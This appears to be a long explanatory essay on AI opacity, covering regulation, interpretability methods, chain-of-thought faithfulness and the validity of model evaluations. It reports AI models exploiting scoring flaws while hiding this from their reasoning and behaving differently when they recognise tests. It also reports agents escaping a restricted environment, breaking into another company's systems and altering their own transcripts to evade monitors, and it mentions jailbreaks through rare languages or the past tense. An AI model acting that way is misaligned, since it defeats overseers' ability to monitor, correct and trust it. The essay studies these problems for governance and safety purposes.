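Governments often know much less than developers. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before release, but Rost found in early 2026 that it relied on companies' cooperation. It could not compel disclosure, require changes or block a release, and if a company refused early access, nobody had a duty to inform Parliament. Legal powers also do not help much without staff to use them. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both national authorities required by the AI Act.

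### From opaque models to opaque institutions

Rost extends the idea of opacity from AI systems to the institutions that govern them. The study compares five arrangements for governing AI, plus the international system of nuclear inspections, which some people propose as a model for AI. It identifies six kinds of opacity.

| Kind | What gets in the way | Rost's example |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information that reviewers could understand | Sentencing tools such as COMPAS |
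| Complexity | An authority has more to review than it can manage | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised in the United States |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal words such as "fairness" into technical specifications, with little democratic input | The EU's AI Act |
| Epistemic | Inspectors have no physical quantity to measure | Nuclear inspection as a model for AI |
| Adversarial | The model detects a test and behaves differently | Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute |
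| Self-referential | A company sets its own rules and judges its own compliance | Developers' voluntary safety commitments |

According to Rost, disclosure stops working in the adversarial and self-referential cases, because the model adapts to being examined or the company controls both the evidence and its interpretation. Rost rated the arrangements alone and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. The sample also cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. American medical device regulation showed less strain than the oversight of sentencing tools, even though the devices are more sophisticated, so good institutions evidently make a difference.

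Some of the six kinds are not new, and some are not kinds of opacity. Proprietary opacity is the same as Burrell's secrecy. Complexity opacity is the problem of the long rulebook applied to devices. The regulator's staff can assess any one device, but the number of devices keeps growing while the agency has lost about 15% of its workforce. Regulatory opacity is a new kind. Someone might understand a lending model perfectly and still be unable to find out who decided what "fair" means in the standard it has to meet.

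Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but a test of an AI model can only show that the model has an ability, not that it lacks one. Adversarial opacity, in which a system behaves differently under examination, is a more distinctive problem because Burrell and Humphreys did not consider such systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) confirms that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Yet this problem depends on the mismatch that Burrell described. If evaluators could work out from the parameters what a model would do outside the test, its behaviour during the test would not mislead them.

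Self-referential opacity is better described as a lack of accountability. Rost's example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its safety policy, which outside observers thought weakened several commitments. They could see the change but had no power to object to it, so an independent authority would help where more disclosure would not.

### Is inscrutability a fallacy?

Kroll (2018) objects in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that calling systems black boxes excuses the people who build and use them. Organisations acquire software for a purpose, and somebody decides that it serves that purpose well enough. That person must have had reasons, which a regulator can ask for and test. Kroll considers it a "category error" to call such a system inscrutable, because responsibility lies with the people who chose the tool, not with its machinery.

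Kroll describes two ways to understand a system without tracing its computation. An investigator can study the design, including what the makers wanted, which alternatives they rejected and how they tested the result. The investigator can also measure inputs, outputs and outcomes, as ProPublica did for COMPAS. If a credit model has learned that well-dressed borrowers repay their loans, Kroll would have the lender reject it during validation, because nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. He calls it malpractice for a lender to use a model without good reason to think it adequate.

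The health-care algorithm in the previous section supports his view. Obermeyer and colleagues traced its bias to the choice of target without having to follow its internal calculations.

However, Kroll's approach is more useful to a regulator deciding whether the bank should use the system than to an applicant who wants to know why she was refused. He accepts this and opposes an individual right to explanation, partly because a plausible explanation can make people trust a wrong answer and partly because individual explanations miss effects on whole groups. He also concedes that audits may not uncover how a system works, and that the people who need design records generally cannot get them. He therefore allows for some opacity, but argues that much of it should be treated as somebody's choice.

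Kroll's approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because "fit for purpose" has no single meaning for them. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems can answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in an image, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Developers may not even know what their models are used for. IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the transparency index, say they lack key information from deployers about how people use their models.

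Kroll could reply that the duty to show fitness passes to the deployer. That works fairly well for the bank, which can test its system on past loans. It works less well for a chatbot or an agent that must handle whatever people ask, because the deployer cannot list the tasks in advance. Kroll might then say that releasing such a system is malpractice. This would be consistent, but it is an argument for restricting the system and does not show that anyone understands it.

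### The link between model and world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan also doubts that complexity is the main obstacle, although she is writing about science and not regulation. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that the main thing preventing scientists from learning about the world from a model is a lack of evidence connecting the model to what they are studying, which Sullivan calls *link uncertainty*. For example, a model that detects skin cancer in photographs of moles may be as complex as one that rates job applicants' honesty from photographs of their faces. Doctors have independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, but employers have no comparable evidence about faces and honesty, and publishing the honesty model's parameters would not provide any.

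Link uncertainty also explains how a transparent system can fail. A hospital could publish a one-line formula that ranks patients by their expected cost. The formula would be easy to understand but still a poor guide to who needs care.

In a later restatement, Sullivan says that the high-level features a model relies on matter, not the inner details of how it works. But those features may be hard to identify without looking inside the model. A cancer model might be responding to the rulers that doctors place beside suspicious moles, and it would do well in tests as long as the test photographs contained rulers too. Sullivan has since given internal transparency a larger role, arguing in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that scientists need more of it when *inductive risk* is greater. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on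 uncertain evidence. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions whether link uncertainty is as serious an obstacle as Sullivan and many others think.

A general-purpose language model has no single link between its outputs and the world that can be checked. A bank, a clinic and a law firm may all use the same model, but each relies on a different link, and evidence for one does little to establish the others. Published test results are a poor substitute, because none of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately discloses how far its test questions overlap with its training data. A clinic therefore cannot tell from a high score on medical questions whether the model has medical knowledge or was trained on those questions.

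## Explaining a model from the inside

*Interpretability* research responds to opacity by studying the computation itself. How good an explanation has to be depends on how it will be used. In the loan case, the applicant wants grounds to contest the refusal, such as a wrong figure or a change that would have got her the loan. An inspector wants to verify what the bank or the developer claims about the model, such as that it ignores ethnicity. If the system starts refusing people for no good reason, an investigator wants to find the cause so that somebody can remove it. All three need an explanation that is true of the model, but a false one can be just as convincing.

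### Dividing the credit among the inputs

A common way to explain a score is *feature attribution*, which gives each input a share of the result. Many methods use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate in a game. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average output when it receives only the inputs in the set S, and let n be the number of inputs. The Shapley value of input i is

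φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when i's turn comes.

Suppose a model estimates a loan applicant's risk of default from her income and debts. Without either figure, it gives the average risk of 10%. Her low income alone raises the estimate to 20%, her high debts alone raise it to 30%, and the two together raise it to 60%.

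φ(income) = ½ × [(20 − 10) + (60 − 30)] = 20 points

φ(debts) = ½ × [(30 − 10) + (60 − 20)] = 30 points

The shares add up to the 50 points that separate her from the average. Her debts' share is 30 points, but exchanging them for a typical applicant's would cut her risk by 40, from 60% to 20%. The Shapley value is lower because it averages that effect with the smaller one that debts have when income is unknown.

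The method also requires a choice about how to fill in the inputs withheld from the model. Suppose the model uses only income, the bank's form also records postcodes, and everyone in the applicant's postcode has the same income as she does. One version of the method fills in a missing income at random from all applicants, and gives income 50 points and postcode none. Another version fills it in from applicants with the same postcode. Knowing her postcode is then as good as knowing her income, so each gets 25 points. An inspector checking whether the model uses postcodes would conclude from the first version that it does not and from the second that it does, even though both calculations are correct.

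In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna and colleagues (2022) found that popular attribution methods often disagree in practice about the same prediction, and that practitioners tend to resolve these disagreements with rules of thumb.

Even if attribution methods agreed with one another, their results might not show how a model's output responds to its inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) studies methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between this output and the average one, and *linear* if the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. Shapley values have both properties. The paper proves that if the class of possible models is rich enough, such a method can give an input any share, regardless of how the output responds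 to that input near the case in question.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the model's output minus its average output, so a single input must receive the whole difference. Suppose two models predict an applicant's risk from her debts alone. If both put it at 60%, against an average of 10%, both must attribute 50 percentage points to her debts. Yet paying off £1,000 might lower her predicted risk under one model and raise it under the other. Someone who saw just the attribution could only guess whether the payment would lower or raise her risk.

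This worst-case result shows that misleading models exist, not that banks often use them, and it is of little concern to a bank whose model is a simple weighted sum. However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail even on extremely simple functions if the inputs matter only as a group, and proposes scoring groups instead.

### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin drew a more radical conclusion in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that was always right would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. She recommended using models that people can understand without a separate explanation.

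Rudin's best-known example is an alternative to COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending whose workings are secret. Her model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS. A defendant can see which rule applied and dispute the count of offences, or object in principle to the use of sex as a criterion.

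Marx and colleagues found many equally accurate models, which supports Rudin's case because there is a fair chance that one of them is short enough to read. Lenders and courts that work from tables of figures should therefore have to show that a readable model would do worse before they use an opaque one.

Her approach does not extend well to language. A column headed "income" means the same thing in every row, but the meaning of a word depends on its context. A readable rule that penalises the word "bankruptcy" would count against a bankruptcy lawyer as well as an applicant who went bankrupt. Nobody has produced a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or hold a conversation. A bank can still reduce its reliance on an unreadable model by using a language model only to extract the income and debts from an application, and a readable scorecard to make the decision. The loan officer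 can then check the extracted figures against the documents. This does not work when the text is itself the product, as with a chatbot.

### Features and circuits

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the computation inside models that are too large to read. A language model turns each fragment of text into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and updates that list layer by layer. Researchers can record every number, but the numbers are hard to interpret because a single one seldom seems to stand for a single thing. In one image model, for example, a unit responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

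The leading explanation has been *superposition*, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than units to represent them with, and so spreads each concept over many units. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation h and computes a much longer list of numbers f, known as features, and then tries to rebuild h from f alone. Training minimises

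‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × Σ f(i)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers hope a feature which is active only occasionally will correspond to something recognisable, such as a city or a tone of voice.

Researchers then have to find out what each feature represents, usually by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. An autoencoder can have millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses another language model to label them and then scores the labels. A label is only a hypothesis, so researchers test it by turning the feature up or down and checking whether the output changes as the label predicts.

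Features show what a model represents but not how it gets from a question to an answer. Researchers study this process by estimating how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output, then drawing the strongest influences as a graph. A connected set of features that does a recognisable job is called a *circuit*.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a set of circuits from the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. In another case, features for the word "rabbit" were active before the model began the line of verse that would end with it. When the model added two numbers, one pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.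 Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which did not match those pathways.

These explanations are real and backed by interventions, but they cover little. The researchers got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a person several hours. A loan application with bank statements attached runs to thousands of words, and the agents of 2026 produce far more text than that.

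### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Reading the model's own account would take much less work. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls this text *faithful* to the extent that its steps correspond to the process that produced the answer. The model's explanation of the sum in the previous example was unfaithful.

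Doubts about faithfulness go back to at least 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two early findings. Turpin and colleagues showed that models would rationalise an answer they had taken from a superficial cue in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors into them, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. This suggests that the answers did not depend entirely on the written steps.

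*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, reports a more direct test. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option, and others hid the answer in metadata or presented it as the result of unauthorised access. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% and 19% respectively.

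In a second experiment, researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

When a hint gives away the answer, a model can easily use it without writing out any working, so these rates may not apply to harder tasks. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this objection in 2025. They found that when a hint was complicated enough for the model to need its chain of thought to use it, the text almost always revealed that it had done so. This is reassuring about long, difficult tasks, such as planning a cyberattack, but less so about a loan refusal, where a name or a postcode could change the decision without any written working.

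Models also give unfaithful explanations when no hints are planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found models giving the same answer to opposite versions of standard questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Models that reason at length before answering did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*. A chain of thought may be accurate in everything it includes and still omit the factor a monitor needs to see.

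The events of July 2026 showed both the value and the weakness of written reasoning. AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its current monitoring of chains of thought, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the agents had also researched how to alter their own transcripts. METR found successful alterations, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out better ones it had missed.

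Newer models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Written reasoning is therefore useful evidence now, but a regulator that based a permanent rule on it would be relying on something developers may not be able to preserve.

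### Translating activations into text

Since 2025, researchers have made rapid progress in combining the two approaches by training a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls any tool that turns an activation into text a *reader*.

One kind of tool answers researchers' questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that receives a prompt with blank slots, into which researchers insert activations from the model they are studying. They can then ask, for example, whether the studied model represents the user as a doctor. *LatentQA* describes how to train such a tool on activations paired with questions and answers. A weakness of these tools is that a question can suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations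 of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points in either direction.

Their own tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, needs no question. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recreate the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to do better with the descriptions it gets. Researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

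1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this measure compares lists of numbers, not claims. A description can therefore allow a good reconstruction without being true. For example, the verbaliser might mention a particular Korean king whenever a text was about Korean history. The reconstructor would learn that the name signalled Korean history, and the score would be high even if the text never mentioned the king.

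Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has just read, though the general theme is usually right. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, which *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also highlights. Claims that recur over several neighbouring fragments are more likely to be true, which gives investigators a useful rule of thumb. But this rule comes from claims about the text, which anyone can check. It may not hold for claims about what the model was "thinking", which nobody can check in the same way.

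Untrained verbalisers produced nonsense, so the researchers first taught them to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this also introduces unknown biases. Some of the descriptions may sound like thoughts because the training examples did.

There is better evidence that the descriptions are connected to the model's computation. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which is evidence against a hidden code. The researchers also returned to the rhyming couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits elsewhere in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then stopped rhyming with "rabbit"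 and often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, but it should not have worked at all if the description had no connection to the computation.

### Why the laboratories changed course

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of fully explaining a model's mechanisms in terms of understandable parts. This had proved difficult, and translation into text was proving tractable. Lindsey also argues that developers need to know now what a model was responding to when it acted, because Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now favours work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains.

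Anthropic already runs monitors based on the new tools in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is credible because developers have an incentive to speak well of their own safety tools. Regulators should not accept a clean result from such a monitor as sufficient grounds for releasing a model.

Some researchers think the laboratories gave up on full explanation too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis and that researchers can read a network's individual units directly. Almost none of the last-layer units made sense in the image model that first led researchers to think otherwise, but 99% to 100% did after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable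 Basis*, extend the claim to language models and find that a short description can capture and predict what most units do.

If this result holds up, it removes one obstacle, which is that single units are unintelligible. The computation would still be too long to follow, much as it was for the benefits office with 200,000 plain rules. The blogger testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the result applies to those laboratories' models, because their designs are secret.

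### Contesting, verifying and investigating

The applicant benefits least from these explanation methods. If the bank uses a readable scorecard, she can see why it refused her and check the figures. If it uses a neural network, an attribution may mislead her about what to change, the model's written reasons may leave out what mattered, and a translation of its activations into words may contain invented details. She would do better to ask the bank to rerun her application with the debts lowered or the postcode changed, which requires good records but no understanding of how the model works internally.

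Inspectors are in a better position when a single discovery can refute the claim they are checking. For example, developers sometimes claim to have removed hazardous knowledge from a model through further training, known as unlearning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models trained to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An inspector who saw only a model's answers might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

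The claim that the lending model ignores ethnicity is harder to verify. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took activations from a small open model while it read English essays by people with nine different native languages. The same model could usually identify the writer's native language more accurately from translations of a few of those activations than from the essay itself. So a model's activations may encode a trait that the model would not report, and an inspector could discover this. But the model might not use that trait in its decisions. To show that it affected a refusal, the inspector would have to alter the part of the activation that encodes it and see whether the decision changed.

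Finding no harmful aims would prove even less. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate that a model has harmful aims, but says that failure to do so "tells us little". Part of the reason is the amount of computation required. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 fragments of text for each activation it describes, so using it to read every activation in a transcript of more than about ten thousand fragments is impractical. An inspector has to sample the activations in longer transcripts, and may miss the ones that reveal a harmful aim.

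Current interpretability methods are most useful to investigators, who start from a known fault and can check a lead by other means. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a foreigner long before it replied. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect a particular error in the training data, and they found a set of foreign-language questions that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

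They also ran a controlled test on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal this. Without seeing the training data, AI agents using the translator could find the underlying cause of the model's odd habits, while agents using sparse autoencoders could not do so reliably. But the agents with the translator did not find significantly more of the habits themselves. The output of a translator trained on a later layer also never explicitly mentioned the scoring flaws, so an investigator who chose that layer would have missed the main clue.

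All these uses require access to the model's parameters or activations. A bank that rents its model does not have this access, and a regulator may have no power to demand it. In the Hugging Face case, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either.

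## Testing a model that is not understood

Nobody can yet examine a model's parameters and predict what it will do, so developers and regulators mostly test it. An *evaluation* gives a model tasks and records its outputs without examining how the model produced them. Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on such tests when deciding whether to release a model.

An engineer can use the strength of steel to calculate how a bridge will carry an untested load. No comparable theory exists for neural networks, so the argument for releasing one is usually that it behaved well in tests and will therefore behave well in use. That follows only if there were enough tests, they measured what they were supposed to measure, they resembled real use, and the model's behaviour did not depend on signs that it was being tested.

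### How much a clean record proves

Suppose evaluators run 10,000 tests, each an independent random draw from the situations the model will meet, and the model passes them all. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The evaluators can work out the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

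When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3 / n

After a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300,000 failures a day.

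The true rate could be far lower, but these tests cannot show that. The evaluators would need three billion clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day. How much this matters depends on the failure, since few people would mind 300,000 clumsy sentences, but that many wrong drug doses would be a disaster. Systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but according to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance for AI.

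Even the limit of 3 in 10,000 is optimistic, because real tests are seldom independent. If evaluators write 100 scenarios with 100 wordings each, and the model reacts the same way to every wording of a scenario, they have effectively run only 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%. The limit also assumes that every failure is detected. If the grading program catches only half of them, the limit doubles. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to detect models cheating on its tests, and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

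When the tests do not resemble real use, the rule of three gives no limit on the failure rate in real use. If 5% of requests come in languages that the tests left out, a model could get a perfect score and still fail every one of those requests. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that was rare in its training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

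Misuse is even harder to test for, because attackers do not choose their requests at random. A phrasing that defeats the safeguards may be one in a million, but once somebody finds it, thousands of people can copy it. Developers therefore hire *red teams*, who search for weaknesses as an attacker would. A red team can find failures that random testing would miss, but its results cannot be used to calculate a failure rate. They also depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what tools the model has. Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the team had little time or access.

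### Whether a test measures what its name says

Most published tests of language models are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. GSM8K, for example, is a benchmark of school word problems that is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. A model scores a point when its answer exactly matches the correct one, so a model that had memorised the answers would score very well without reasoning.

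According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if the scores were the abilities themselves.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) carried out the largest check on these practices in *Measuring what Matters*. They narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, to 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. A team of 29 experts examined each one.

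| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Use a contested definition (among those that give one) | 47.8% |
| Offer some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compare results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Safety tests often rely on contested definitions. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as one example, since a model can score well on one researcher's idea of harm and badly on another's. The lack of statistics is easier to fix but can mislead just as much. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a gap of two percentage points between two models may well be luck.

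More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on readily available data, such as old exam papers. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

Poor validity can also make a model look less capable than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a special format that is itself difficult for some models. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a model that has the knowledge but gets the format wrong would look safe. Questionnaires about a model's political slant may also fail to measure it accurately.

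When two reviewers examined the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A benchmark whose makers offer no evidence of validity may still be valid. The review also covers only academic benchmarks up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the tests that developers now run privately, and they publish few of the results. Despite these limits, the review's findings mean that a regulator should not accept a benchmark's name as a description of what it measures.

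### From the test to real use

A valid test can still be a poor guide if the model behaves differently outside it. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the *evaluation gap*. One of their main examples is *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The researchers trained models to sound warmer, using replies rewritten with instructions to add reassurance and caring language but keep every factual detail. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories, agreeing with false beliefs and giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable models.

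The researchers found the errors in an experiment, before any such model reached the public, so the study does not quite support Bengio and colleagues' conclusion that some harms appear only once a model is in use. Better tests could have caught the errors, but the usual ones did not. This is a practical concern for any company that retrains a model to suit its brand and relies on the developer's scores for the original version.

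Their other example, a medical study, is weaker. Models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers over more than 300,000 interactions. This finding means little without a failure rate, because even a model that failed once in 10,000 interactions would have given about 30 bad answers.

Safety tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared OpenAI researchers' observations of how agents on long tasks respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations during real work. All six models they studied behaved worse in the tests. A regulator who relied on those tests would have overestimated the danger, which is a safer mistake than underestimating it.

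An obvious remedy is to build the tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations to test the forecasts they had made from the simulated replies.

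Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. In 13 cases, the rate of one kind of forbidden content changed substantially from one release to the next. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before.

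But the correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others and any sensible forecast would reflect that. Overall, the simulation did about as well as simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. It was more useful when a rate changed by at least half, beating that simple assumption in 8 of 11 cases. Its worst error was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers can probably reduce.

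The method can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only if they occurred in at least 0.003% of cases. The rule of three gives the same figure as the upper limit on the failure rate after 100,000 tests without a failure. At a billion uses a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The method also relies on old conversations, which cannot include the things people will try only with a new model.

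Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and send requests to other computers, and giving an unreleased agent access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate those systems' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When the imitator had access to the original records and a copy of the code, among other aids, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing.

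### Models that recognise tests

Realistic tests matter more when a model can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It seems to have identified most of the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

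That experiment shows what the model can recognise when asked, but models also mention unprompted that they may be being tested. In tests designed to reveal whether a model would secretly pursue its own aims, GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned an evaluation in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

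When a model can recognise tests, its good behaviour in them is weaker evidence that it is safe, although recognising a test is not itself misbehaviour and a safe model may do it too. Suppose evaluators think a model is equally likely to be safe or to be one that misbehaves a fifth of the time when it sees no sign of a test. They run 20 tests and the model passes them all. If it cannot recognise tests, an unsafe model would have had only about a 1% chance of passing them all (0.8^20), so the evaluators can be about 99% confident that this one is safe. If an unsafe model would recognise every test and behave well, the 20 passes are no evidence of safety and the evaluators should stay at 50%. If it would recognise 95% of the tests, their confidence should rise only to about 55%. In all three cases, they have no reason to think the model less safe than they did at the start.

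Evaluators therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Developers publish little about this, as the blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for signs that the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But it gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

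There are few experiments on this question, and their results seem to conflict at first. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling an agent it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was about changed its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real work. For instance, an agent might mistake a warning for an obstacle it is supposed to overcome as part of the test.

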